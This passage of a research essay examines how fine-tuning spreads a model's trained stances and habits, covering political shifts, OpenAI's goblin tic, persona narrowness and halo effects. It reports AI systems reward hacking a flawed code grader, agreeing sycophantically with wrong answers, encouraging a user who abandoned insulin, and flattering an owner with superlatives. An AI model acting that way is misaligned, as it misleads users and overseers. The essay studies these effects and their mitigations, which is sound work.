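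The right-trained and left-trained models shifted in opposite directions in all ten of the main categories. The right-trained model's shifts included −0.32 on criminal justice, −0.17 on health and −0.13 on cultural taste. Answers on everyday matters such as food and drink shifted less, and answers to questions such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing hardly changed. On new economics questions, the right-trained model shifted by −0.26 and the left-trained one by +0.24. Their average shifts over the ten categories were −0.20 and +0.20, so both have a spread ratio of about 0.8. The ratios in the company experiment, which used a different scale, were 0.01 to 0.03.

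The judge's instructions classify an emphasis on individual responsibility as right-leaning and an emphasis on systemic causes as left-leaning, even when the topic isn't political. An economist's vocabulary could therefore affect the score without any change of opinion. Judges from other companies gave results in the same direction but not always of the same size. Graham and colleagues also used tests without a judge, three of which are in the table.

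| Test | Original GPT-4.1 | Right-trained | Balanced | Left-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's average shift, ten categories | – | −0.20 | −0.05 | +0.20 |
| Left-leaning choices between 159 pairs of answers | 70% | 42% | 59% | 86% |
| Survey answers: similarity to Democrats minus similarity to Republicans | 0.047 | 0.008 | 0.034 | 0.072 |
| Political Compass, economic (−10 is left) | −8.4 | −4.0 | −3.5 | −10.0 |
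| Political Compass, social (−10 is libertarian) | −8.1 | −6.6 | −5.7 | −9.5 |

On the first three tests, the balanced model fell between the other two, as expected if the slant of the training answers matters. On the Political Compass, it moved further right than the model trained on right-leaning answers. This agrees with Kamal and colleagues and means that a shift on that test alone is poor evidence that a model has learned a political position.

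The most alarming result was the right-trained model's shift toward extreme right-wing views, but a good part of this shift seems to come from training on academic economics, whatever its slant. When asked what it thought of Black people, the right-trained model attributed remaining disparities mainly to skills and preferences rather than discrimination. On 85 prompts meant to draw out extreme right-wing views, average extremity was 0.09 for the original model and 0.28 for both the right-trained and balanced models. In a second run with more answers, it was 0.14 for the original, 0.40 for the right-trained model and 0.29 for the balanced model.

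The right-trained model's choices were also less stable. In the test with pairs of answers, it chose the left-leaning answer 62% of the time when that answer came first and 23% when it came second. Reversing the order changed its majority choice on 40% of the pairs, compared with 18% for the original model and 4% for the left-trained one. The table averages the results from both orders, which corrects for the order bias but doesn't show how unstable the choices were.

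The results for a smaller open model, Gemma 3 12B, are weaker. The judge's scores shifted by −0.04 after right-leaning training and +0.09 after left-leaning training, but they also shifted by −0.06 after balanced training. On this measure, only the leftward shift is clearly due to the slant of the answers. In the test with pairs, however, the right-trained Gemma moved further right than the balanced one.

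The economics experiment is much better evidence of a learned ideology than the sports experiment. Its right- and left-trained models differ by 0.40 on the judge's scale, and their shared shift is about zero. Terry found the opposite pattern.

### Prompts, mixtures and neurons

Graham and colleagues also put five of the training examples into a prompt for the original GPT-4.1 and told it to keep the same perspective and values on all topics. The right-leaning examples moved its economics answers by −0.21, nearly as far as training did, but moved its answers in the other ten categories by only −0.01 on average. The left-leaning examples moved its economics answers by +0.17 and its answers in the other categories by about +0.15. So five examples were enough to spread a left-leaning stance to other topics but not a right-leaning one, perhaps because GPT-4.1 already leans left.

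Mixing ordinary data into training also affected the two models unevenly. Graham and colleagues added 200 generic answers about programming, productivity and everyday tasks to each set of 200 economics answers. The left-trained model kept about half of its shift (+0.10) and still differed significantly from the original in all ten categories. The right-trained model's average shift fell to −0.02, with significant shifts only on the environment and science. The original GPT-4.1 wrote the generic answers, so they may have pulled the model back toward its usual leaning.

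Balanced examples like those in the Starbucks experiment may therefore not confine every stance equally well.

*Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a possible mechanism. It identified individual units, or neurons, associated with political answers in four models. About 4.35% of all neurons were associated with politics in general, and 0.65% with a particular topic. If training on tax policy changes the general neurons, answers about policing could change too. Nobody has checked this in Graham's models.

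Distance from the training topic may also matter more than Graham's results suggest. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on liberal and conservative conversations and found that the shift weakened as questions moved further from politics, though it still affected results on a test of gender bias. Documents with facts about factory farming or the gig economy changed a model's sentiment on those topics but not its behavior in other tasks. An attitude seems to spread further when the training data states a position than when it gives facts that would support that position.

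### Country music succeeded where Southern teams failed

Graham and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on 100 short answers about music. One set favored country over hip-hop, and the other did the reverse. The country set never mentioned politics, yet training on it moved the model by about −0.22 on the ten categories and put it in the right-wing authoritarian part of the Political Compass, at +3.4 and +6.1. This shift was much larger than the one from balanced economics answers, so general instability is an unlikely explanation.

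Both this dataset and Terry's Southern list rely on a cultural association with conservatism, but the music answers also included reasons. One recommended Johnny Cash and Willie Nelson for children because they offered "Real songs with real instruments, and lyrics that aren't filthy." This praises the two singers and also expresses a traditionalist opinion about what children should hear. Terry's list, which includes Clemson football and Clemson baseball, contains no such opinion.

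The reasons could explain the difference, though the two studies also used different models and the music questions were more varied. A simple test would be to train a model to name Johnny Cash, Willie Nelson and other country singers as its favorites without saying why. If its politics still moved right, that would show that the names alone can cause the shift.

Training on praise for classical music had a less consistent effect. The training text sounded like a snobbish music professor, and the model moved right on personal relationships but left on the environment. Graham and colleagues point out that such a professor doesn't fit neatly on either political side.

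### The same food advice in a different voice

The effect also appears outside politics. Graham and colleagues had Claude answer 100 food safety questions in three ways: as a scientist, as a wellness writer whose facts were still correct, and as a believer in pseudoscience. The judge now scored answers from 0 (rigorous) to 1 (credulous).

| Questions | Before training | Shift, scientist | Shift, accurate wellness writer | Shift, pseudoscience |
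|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.10 | −0.05 | +0.48 | +0.88 |
| Science in general | 0.06 | −0.03 | +0.24 | +0.91 |
| Architecture | 0.24 | −0.19 | +0.53 | +0.71 |
| Hobbies, games and practical skills | 0.34 | −0.27 | +0.27 | +0.59 |

The last row was meant to stay near zero, as it did for economics. Here it moved a lot, which suggests that the models adopted a new tone in every subject. The judge was told to look for warm, wellness-style language, so part of the shift in the third column could come from tone alone.

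A test of how models respond to dangerous delusions provides stronger evidence. The original model scored an average of 0.74 out of 1 for pushing back. The wellness model scored 0.58, although its training data contained correct advice. The pseudoscience model scored 0.10, and encouraged a user who had stopped taking insulin because of "blocked chakras". That model had trained on false claims and also got 16 percentage points worse at school mathematics problems, so general damage may have contributed to its low score. The wellness model did not get worse at mathematics.

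### Wallace rewritten as Trump

In January 2026, a researcher tested whether imitating a politician's voice also brings in politics. The researcher had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 848 excerpts from an essay on evolution, by the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace, as text in the style of Donald Trump's tweets. GPT-4o-mini also rated the political slant of the rewritten excerpts. It labeled nearly all of them neutral, and more of the rest left-wing than right-wing.

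After fine-tuning on the rewritten excerpts, GPT-4.1 gave significantly more authoritarian answers on the Political Compass. A copy trained on an equal mix of rewritten and original excerpts moved in the same direction, but less.

This small experiment used one essay, one trained model and one political test. Balanced economics answers had moved GPT-4.1 by 2.4 points toward authoritarianism on the same test. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test because models lean the same way on other questionnaires. That supports using it to find which way a model leans, but not why fine-tuning changed its answers. Each model took the test ten times, which measures how much one model's answers vary, but not how much the result would vary if the training were repeated.

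Trump's tweets are also boastful, blunt and repetitive, and any of these traits might make a model agree more strongly with harsh statements. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* reports that a coarse style can have broad effects without belonging to any particular person. Rewriting Wallace in the voice of an equally loud sports commentator would help separate the effect of Trump's politics from that of his loud style. A plain rewrite by GPT-4o-mini would test whether the model that wrote the text passed something on through its word choice.

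The shift is still plausible. When Graham and colleagues rewrote their right-leaning economics answers in a chatbot's friendly tone, keeping every argument, the average shift shrank from −0.20 to −0.13. Tone can therefore change how far a political position spreads, but it is less certain that tone alone can produce one.

### Names, positions and voices

| | Sports teams | Economics | Trump's style |
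|---|---|---|---|
| What the data taught | Support for named teams, without reasons | Argued positions on one subject | One person's way of talking about evolution |
| Examples per model | 98 or 99 | 200 | 848 rewritten excerpts |
| Trained model | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 |
| Political result | Wider answers, no clear direction | Shifts in the direction of the training | More authoritarian on one test |
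| Most useful missing control | Lists that mix the regions | Neutral academic answers on another subject | An equally brash voice without Trump's politics |

Only the sports experiment trained models simply to favor named entities, and its political effects had no consistent direction. Training on economics answers that praised no one had a consistent effect. This suggests that the arguments accompanying a preference may matter more for political spread than the preference itself, although a model could learn both as parts of one persona.

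For Brindle, the reasons the training answers give for calling its cars safe would then matter. "The side airbags did well in the crash test" is not political, but "Brindle's engineers know more about safety than any government inspector" also expresses an opinion on regulation. A model trained on two thousand answers like the second might well apply that opinion to food factories.

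## ChatGPT's goblins and the limits of a trained persona

ChatGPT's users could once choose a personality for the chatbot, such as Friendly, Professional or Nerdy. While training the Nerdy personality, OpenAI accidentally rewarded metaphors about goblins, and goblins then appeared in the other personalities' answers too. Because ChatGPT was in public use, OpenAI could count how often goblins came up in real conversations, and it reported the counts in *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

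### How the goblins got out

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar with them. OpenAI looked into its verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the investigators to check those too. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company did not find this alarming at the time.

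GPT-5.4 brought a much bigger rise a few months later. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblins. A Nerdy response therefore contained, on average, about 78 times as many goblins as any other response:

(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

The Nerdy system prompt instructed the model to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". These instructions explain some whimsy, but not why it so often involved goblins or why mentions of goblins became more frequent from one model to the next.

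The investigators found a more likely cause in reinforcement learning. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage a nerdy style tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they checked.

That reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet during training, mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same relative proportion with and without the prompt. The absolute increases could still have been very different. Suppose goblins appear in 0.1% of answers with the prompt and 0.002% of answers without it, and both rates grow fortyfold, to 4% and 0.08%. The spread ratio is then only 0.078 ÷ 3.9 = 0.02. A constant vector would also produce equal relative growth, but OpenAI gives no evidence from the model's activations, so the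 resemblance doesn't establish that such a vector caused the spread.

In actual use, the growth in goblin mentions varied widely by personality. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, mentions rose by 3,881% under Nerdy, 737% under Quirky and 265% under Friendly, and fell under Efficient and Professional, according to an OpenAI chart cited in PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'*. The habit seems to have spread furthest to the personalities most like Nerdy. But users choose their own personality, and people who want a professional chatbot may ask about different things, which could explain some of the difference.

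OpenAI also suspects a feedback loop. Training rewarded a playful style, and some rewarded answers mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned them more often. Some of its answers then became examples for supervised fine-tuning, which made goblins even more common. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". The search also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

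GPT-5.5 never launched with a Nerdy personality, yet it used these words more than GPT-5.4 did. This is consistent with the feedback loop, but GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may also have affected it directly. OpenAI doesn't describe training a copy without the reward, or one without the reused answers, which would show how much each contributed.

OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so the company added an instruction to Codex. The instruction begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and makes an exception for creatures that are clearly relevant, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it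 nerdy* (2026) reports that people noticed this line and their questions prompted the company's explanation.

The goblins took time to disappear. TidBITS's *ChatGPT's Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI's Fixes* (May 2026) describes ChatGPT blaming "a tidy little file-format goblin wearing a necktie" during a long conversation about a presentation.

### A habit, not an opinion of goblins

Mentioning goblins often is a verbal habit, and a small informal test, *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, suggests that it was unrelated to the models' attitude toward goblins. The tester asked several models ten times each whether goblins were good or bad. Without a system prompt, GPT-5.5 answered "Bad" every time and GPT-5.4 eight times. GPT-5.1, whose launch had brought the first known rise in goblin mentions, always answered "Good". With the Codex prompt, which contains the ban on goblins, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5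 answered "Good" all ten times, so their answers hardly reflected a stable opinion.

The same test shows how easily a tester can miss a trained habit. When asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 wrote "giraffe" all ten times. It mentioned no goblins in ten answers about fantasy and adventure. The tester concluded that training on human feedback was probably not the cause, because it should have produced goblins in the fantasy answers too, but conceded the point when OpenAI published its explanation. Meanwhile, Arena, a site where people compare models, had found creature words becoming more common in its own traffic. The goblins appeared mostly in metaphors, which questions with one-word answers don't prompt.

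### The default persona

Knowing what prompts change in a model helps explain why a habit trained under one prompt appears under others. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped the personas that three open models can adopt in *The Assistant Axis*. They told each model to play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and asked it 240 questions in each role. For each role, they averaged the model's internal activations over its answers to get one vector. They then looked for the direction along which these vectors differed most.

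In all three models, that direction had reviewers and consultants near one end and characters such as bards or ghosts near the other. The default assistant, which answers when nobody assigns a role, lay almost at the consultants' end, 0.03 from the edge on a scale where the whole range of roles is 1. Pushing the activations away from that end made the models more likely to take on other identities completely, so the direction affects behavior.

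*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that this default persona also influences a model's answers when the model plays another role. A new behavior should therefore appear in every role if training changes the default persona, but stay in one role if training changes only what is specific to that role.

Their first evidence is suggestive. They trained Qwen3-4B, without a system prompt, to accept harmful requests, and its acceptance rate rose from 0% to 100%. A prompt telling the trained model to refuse lowered the rate to 26.2%, while the untrained model accepted none under the same prompt. A prompt telling the untrained model to accept everything raised its rate to only 76.1%. Default behavior therefore persisted against instructions in both directions, but this could also happen because a small model follows instructions imperfectly.

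### How narrow is a trained behavior?

Zhao and colleagues then trained the same behavior under different system prompts and measured how far it spread. Their measure is called narrowness:

Δ(*t*) = B(*t*; *t*) − (1 ÷ *n*) × Σ B(*o*; *t*)

Here *t* is the system prompt used in training, and *o* is another prompt used only in testing. B(*o*; *t*) is the average rate of the behavior when the model trained under *t* answers under *o*, so B(*t*; *t*) is the rate under the training prompt. The sum Σ covers all *n* other prompts, except any that explicitly ask for the behavior. Δ is the rate under the training prompt minus the average rate under those other prompts.

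For example, Qwen3-4B learned to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." Afterward it mentioned them in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others, giving a narrowness of 16.6 percentage points. If the untrained model never mentioned goblins, the spread ratio would be 39.4 ÷ 56.0, or about 0.7. High narrowness means little spread. A narrowness near zero can mean either that the behavior spread completely or that the model learned nothing, so the rates themselves are needed to tell which.

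The full experiment covered four behaviors: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with wrong answers to arithmetic problems, and reward hacking in code. Zhao and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on each behavior under each of 15 prompts, producing 120 fine-tuned models. The prompts included a secretary, an amnesiac, an alchemist's homunculus and a string of random words.

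Before any of this training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model from its default persona. They placed the prompt before 10,000 web texts and averaged the activations at the last piece of input, which gave a vector μ(*t*). The distance is

*d*(*t*) = 1 − cos(μ(*t*), μ(default))

where cos is the cosine similarity, and the result is an average over several middle layers. A distance of 0 means that the two vectors point the same way.

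Behaviors trained farther from the default persona stayed narrower. The correlation between distance and narrowness, averaged over the four behaviors, was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. In the abstract, Zhao and colleagues mistakenly wrote that *similarity* to the default goes with narrowness, but their results and figures show the opposite.

These correlations were strong enough to be useful, but they varied between behaviors and left much unexplained. Zhao and colleagues recommend using distance only to rank training prompts by how well they will confine a behavior, not to calculate how far it will spread.

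An odd prompt may confine a behavior simply because the model can easily recognize the prompt, whatever persona it evokes. A separate experiment by Zhao and colleagues counts against this explanation. They trained Llama to give risky financial advice after one fixed line, then tested it for misaligned answers to general questions. When the line was the easily recognized "The session number is 849172", the model gave misaligned answers 57.1% of the time after that line and 48.8% under other prompts. When the line instead told the model that it was a homunculus, the rates were 67.0% and 27.7%. The new identity confined the behavior better than the arbitrary number did, though not very well.

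### Bees, crows and spreadsheets

Similarity also matters when a model learns from fictional characters. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes training the open model Kimi-K2.6 on thousands of short stories about human helpers. When told not to do something, the helpful ones started talking about bees and the dismissive ones about crows. Other versions of the data swapped the two animals. In ordinary chats after training, the model copied the helpful characters' quirk about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' about 10%. A system prompt that made the model dismissive reversed the preference. The model had learned both quirks and favored the one from the character it most resembled.

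Characters also passed their preferences to the model. In another set of stories, a helper's body language suggested that the helper liked spreadsheets and disliked comforting people, but the helper never said so and always gave good advice. The researchers also made stories with the opposite preferences and a neutral version. They then had the model choose between a spreadsheet task and an emotional support task, and between a logic puzzle and a request for comforting books or films, tasks the stories had not covered.

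| Stories used in training | Chose the spreadsheet task | Chose the logic puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 43% | 36% |
| Helper likes spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Helper dislikes spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

Compared with the neutral version, the first preference has a spread ratio of 25 ÷ 23, or about 1.1, and the second a ratio of 4 ÷ 27, or about 0.15. Both sets of stories taught a liking for one task and a dislike of the other, so these ratios don't show that liking spreads further than dislike. The result does show that a model can acquire a preference from the manner of a character it resembles and apply it to tasks the character never faced.

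### Tracing the behavior to parts of the prompt

If a shared persona carries a behavior from role to role, its influence should show up in a part of the input that all roles share. Zhao and colleagues looked for this influence with activation patching. As a trained model read a prompt, they replaced its activations at one layer and only at certain positions with those of the untrained model. If the behavior then became less common, the replaced activations had been contributing to it.

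They compared the effects of patching two sets of positions. The first set contains the system prompt and the marker that opens the user's turn. The second contains the marker that opens the assistant's turn, which is the same in every conversation. In models where mentions of goblins had stayed narrow, patching the first set removed many of them, while patching the second had little effect. The pattern was reversed in the model trained as a helpful assistant, where the mentions had spread widely. Reward hacking showed the same tendency less clearly. In the model trained to hack as a helpful assistant, patching the assistant's marker at a single layer lowered the hacking rate from 72% to 46%.

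This is good evidence about where the behavior enters, but weaker evidence that a persona enters there, because any habit that depends on a marker found in every conversation would appear in all of them.

### The effect of earlier training

One of the 15 prompts was the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model to mention goblins under it, the narrowness was 61.9 points, meaning the goblins hardly spread beyond that prompt. This is puzzling because the goblins in ChatGPT did spread.

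Earlier training may explain the difference. In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then continued the same training under a persona. The table gives the share of answers with goblins, averaged over three personas.

| Goblin training | Under the persona's prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
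| Persona only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt, then persona | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Some of the change in the last row is unsurprising, because the first stage had already made goblins common everywhere. The second stage, training under a persona, had a spread ratio of about 0.01 when used alone, so its effect stayed almost entirely within that persona. After the first stage, the same training raised the rate by 32.6 points under the persona's prompt and 21.6 points elsewhere, a ratio of 0.66.

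ChatGPT may have gone through something similar. If OpenAI fine-tuned the model on its own goblin-filled answers without the Nerdy prompt, the default persona would have learned to mention goblins too. Later rewards under the Nerdy prompt could then have strengthened the habit in every personality. This is speculation, since OpenAI doesn't describe the order of the training steps or the prompts in enough detail to check it.

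Training a model on one behavior can affect how narrowly it later learns another. When a model was trained on goblins with no system prompt and then trained to be sycophantic under a persona, the earlier goblin training reduced the narrowness of the sycophancy from 20.7 to 7.4 points.

To test the role of distance more directly, Zhao and colleagues trained a model under the Nerdy sentence to continue 8,000 web texts as it would have with no system prompt. This cut the distance to the default persona by 94%, from 0.0221 to 0.0014. Training the four behaviors should then have had broader effects, and it did for the three they tested. Narrowness fell from 18.5 to −0.1 points for reward hacking and from 26.0 to 5.6 for sycophancy, but only from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblins. Because most of the goblins' narrowness remained, distance can't be the whole explanation.

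These results also call for some caution because of a control that trained one unrelated persona to imitate another. This barely changed the Nerdy sentence's distance from the default, but sycophancy's narrowness fell to 16.9 and reward hacking's rose to 26.0. Extra training can apparently shift narrowness by 8 or 9 points for reasons other than a change in that distance.

### Holding the default persona in place

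If changes to the default persona cause the spread, preserving that persona should prevent it. Zhao and colleagues call their method persona-preserving regularization. While the model learns a behavior under one prompt, the method penalizes any change in how it answers under a reference prompt, normally no system prompt at all:

total loss = loss on the task + average of D(*f*₀ ‖ *f*)

Under the reference prompt, *f*₀ gives the original model's probabilities for its answers and *f* gives the trained model's. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. The average covers a range of user requests. The divergence is zero when training has not changed the default answers.

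The penalty worked well in supervised fine-tuning. In Qwen3-4B, trained as a helpful assistant, the share of answers with goblins under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the share under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56.0% to 61.0%. Reward hacking under other prompts fell from 69.5% to 10.7%. The penalty applied only to answers without a system prompt, yet it also reduced the spread to prompts it was never applied to, such as a noir detective's. This reduction is some of the best evidence for a shared persona.

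A simpler version, which mixes the original model's own default answers into the training data, worked about as well. Graham and colleagues did much the same when they mixed ordinary answers with economics data, but this suppressed the rightward shift far more than the leftward one.

Zhao and colleagues also tried the method in reinforcement learning, using a form of the penalty suited to answers the model writes itself. Qwen3-4B had to solve programming problems, but a flawed grader accepted any solution if the model supplied its own test and the test raised no error. The table includes two other remedies, an ordinary penalty that discourages change under the training prompt and inoculation prompting, which trains the model with a prompt that openly permits the exploit.

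| Training method | Correct solutions, programmer prompt | Reward hacking across four prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 45.4% | 41.8% to 54.7% |
| With an ordinary penalty | 40.7% | 0% |
| With inoculation prompting | 39.1% | 23.3% to 45.1% |
| With persona-preserving regularization | 44.2% | 0% to 0.2% |

After standard training, the model still exploited the flaw in 53.6% of answers when the prompt forbade it. Persona-preserving regularization nearly eliminated the exploit and kept most of the improvement in correct solutions. The accuracy differences were only a few points and varied between runs, so the reward hacking result is much more reliable.

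The exploit also disappeared under the programmer prompt used in training, even though the penalty did not directly protect that prompt. The method therefore kept the model from learning the exploit instead of confining it to its context. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty made the exploit so rare that reinforcement learning had little chance to reward it.

### Praise under the default persona

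Extending these results to Brindle is an inference, because none of the four behaviors was an attitude toward a named entity. If the engineers train on their two thousand glowing answers with no system prompt, they are training the default persona, so the model should also praise Brindle in other roles. For example, a travel agent or a noir detective built on it would speak warmly of Brindle's safety record.

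However, narrowness measures how far an attitude spreads across prompts, not across subjects. A model could praise Brindle's airbags in every role without also praising the founder's intelligence.

One earlier result also goes against the prediction. Nief and colleagues trained a model to like wolves under Qwen's default system prompt, and the liking was much weaker without that prompt. Training under a default prompt therefore doesn't guarantee that a liking will spread broadly, at least when the model learns it from numbers.

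If Brindle's engineers train the model under a special prompt for the showroom, the praise might still spread, because a showroom adviser is a kind of consultant, and Lu and colleagues' map of personas places consultants close to the default. Training the model as a pirate would probably confine the praise better, but a pirate would suit the showroom less well. Persona-preserving regularization might let the company keep the adviser persona, if the method works for praise as it did for goblins.

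## Why a favorable stance turns into superlatives

Calling Brindle's founder the greatest person alive is much more extreme than praising Brindle in every role. Grok made claims that extreme about Elon Musk in November 2025. This section compares four explanations for such superlatives, and more than one can be true of the same model.

| Explanation | What changes | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
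| A general bonus | Every judgment of the entity gets the same lift | The entity wins close contests first and hopeless ones as the bonus grows. Judgments that don't involve it stay the same. |
| A devoted fan | The character that the answers express | The model gushes about the entity, and its manner also changes in conversations about other people |
| The model's own identity | Which company or owner counts as the model's own | The praise moves elsewhere when a prompt gives the model a different identity |
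| Forced choice | Little or nothing in the model | Answers are extreme when the question demands a winner, and ordinary when it allows a tie or asks for a rating |

### A bonus on every judgment

Preference training often relies on Bradley–Terry models, which infer a hidden strength for each option from many two-way comparisons, as *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (2026) notes. The bonus account adds one term to such a model. Suppose a favored person X gets a fixed bonus g in every comparison with somebody else, Y:

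ln(P(X wins) ÷ P(Y wins)) = quality of X + g − quality of Y

The left side is the log-odds, which is 0 when X and Y are equally likely to win and rises as X's chances improve. In this invented example, X is Brindle's founder and Y is a rival who leads by 3 in fitness and 0.5 in wit.

| Bonus g | Founder wins on fitness | Founder wins on wit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 38% |
| 1 | 12% | 62% |
| 4 | 73% | 97% |

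A bonus of 1 looks like ordinary favoritism. The founder usually wins the close contest but still loses the lopsided one nearly nine times in ten. With a bonus of 4, the founder is likely to win each contest, and the fitness result is the kind of answer people notice and share.

A question about the greatest person has many more candidates than a choice between two people. If the founder has a bonus of g and competes with 99 equally good candidates, the founder's chance of coming first is e^g ÷ (e^g + 99). When the model samples from its probabilities, that chance is 1% without a bonus, 3% with g = 1 and 36% with g = 4. If the model always gives its most likely answer, any bonus above zero puts the founder first every time. A bias too small to notice in a choice between two people can therefore decide the answer to every superlative question, as long as the candidates are close.

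### Why the bonus keeps growing

Suppose the training data contain only contests of wit, the founder wins all of them, and training adjusts nothing but g. The loss on each example is −ln P(X wins), and its slope gives the upward push on g:

push on g = 1 − P(X wins)

The push falls from 0.62 when g is 0 to 0.03 when g is 4, but it never reaches zero. The bonus keeps rising slowly until training stops, because nothing in the data indicates when the founder's winning margin is large enough.

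Examples in which the founder loses push g down. The two pushes balance when the model predicts the same share of wins as the data contain. With a gap of 0.5 in wit, that happens at

g = ln(share of wins ÷ share of losses) + 0.5

| Founder's wins on wit in the data | Where g settles | Resulting wins on fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.9 | 25% |
| 95% | 3.4 | 61% |
| 99% | 5.1 | 89% |
| 100% | Nowhere | Approaches 100% |

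Going from 95 wins in 100 to 99 hardly changes the data, yet it turns a doubtful fitness contest into a fairly safe one.

The illustration changes only g. A real model could fit the same data by rating the founder's wit more highly without changing its rating of the founder's fitness, and then the favorable stance would not spread. In the advertising experiment, Retailer A's lead depended on its mix of good and bad labels, which is consistent with this arithmetic, but that experiment tested only one kind of judgment.

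### Do models judge everything on one scale?

A single favorable bias toward a person can raise a model's ratings of their wit, fitness and honesty only if the model produces those ratings partly by the same process.

There is decent evidence for a shared scale. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found that one direction in a model's activations captures much of the difference between positive and negative text. Swapping only the component along that direction between paired movie-review phrases of opposite sentiment reversed a small model's sentiment classification in 53.5% of cases. Some of the sentiment was stored at tokens that are neutral in themselves, such as commas and names. Since a name can collect sentiment from the text around it, training a favorable stance toward that name could plausibly add extra positive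 sentiment there.

In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) connected judgments of value with judgments of fact. They recorded Qwen2.5-14B's activations as it supported or opposed 175 statements of value and extracted the main direction of variation. The model's activations for true and false statements about alphabetical order lined up along almost the same direction (a correlation of 0.995). Pushing the activations along this direction changed both the model's answers and the reasons it gave. For example, the model defended the false claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet by writing that "i" comes before "h".

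That resembles Grok's appeal to "holistic fitness" when it compared Musk with LeBron James. A model pushed toward a verdict before it writes its reasons may write reasons to match. Its arguments get worse as the push gets stronger. When Lu and colleagues had the model discuss controversial statements, 36.7% of its arguments were sound at the strongest push toward approval, and 66.7% at the strongest push toward disapproval. Nobody has looked for such a direction in Grok.

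Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring g in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They had Gemma 3 27B choose between pairs of tasks and found a direction in its activations that predicts which tasks it prefers. They added this direction at the words describing the first task and subtracted it at the words describing the second. As they varied the strength, the share of choices for the first task went from about 1% to about 99%, a swing of roughly 9 in log-odds. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

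However, the bonus had a limit. When Gilg and colleagues changed the bonus for only one of two harmless tasks, lowering it could completely determine which task the model chose, but raising it had only a small effect. They suspect that the model already rated most harmless tasks near the top of its scale. The formula puts no upper limit on g, so it may overstate how much praise can add when a model already rates someone highly.

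In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) tested whether a good impression stays attached to the thing it was formed about. Models read passages about two places with meaningless names like "Zone K7", and the researchers added a pleasant or unpleasant direction to the activations during the passages about one of them. They switched it off before asking the model to choose where to continue. Five of seven models tended to choose that place when the added direction was pleasant and avoid it when it was unpleasant, although the text was the same in every condition.

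The impression was tied to the place rather than the visitor. In the three models that Berg and Kaiser tested for this, the effect was about as large when the passages described visits by a woman called Maya, and it carried over to predictions about Sam, who had never been to either place. We would expect this from a bonus attached to an entity. In OLMo 2 32B, the effect arose mainly during preference optimization, the same stage at which Parikh's models moved from Nike to Brooks.

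### Halo effects in models

The activation studies show that a general bonus is possible. Halo studies show that models' judgments of unrelated qualities move together, at least for some cues.

The largest study is *Beauty and the Bias* (Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues, 2025), which showed seven image-reading models photographs of 462 people, each with and without a beauty filter. In 33 of the questions, the model had to choose between a good trait and a bad one, such as confident or insecure. The filter made a statistically significant difference to the answers on an average of 92.6% of these questions (the abstract gives 94.8%), nearly always in favor of the good trait. Because each person appeared in both versions, real differences in character can't explain the result.

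The percentage measures how widespread the halo is, not how strong. With 462 faces per version, even a small shift can be statistically significant. A face is also almost no evidence of a person's trustworthiness, so this is what Nisbett and Wilson call the weak halo effect. The models also could not answer "I don't know."

Some halo effects are larger in models than in people. In *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026), Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues had 34 models rate 12 profiles. The models rated the attractive profiles higher than people did and the unattractive ones lower. A label alone can produce a halo effect. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), all 13 models preferred writing labeled as human-written, with effects from 0.40 to 1.50 on a standard scale for differences between proportions, compared with 0.28 in people.

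But models don't exaggerate every halo effect. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that prestige swayed models slightly less than it swayed people, and that credentials swayed them much less. A founder's money and job titles might therefore sway a model less than a good photograph would.

None of these studies trained a model to favor anyone. They make it plausible that praise for one quality increases praise for others, but they don't show how large the effect can become through training.

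### A devoted fan

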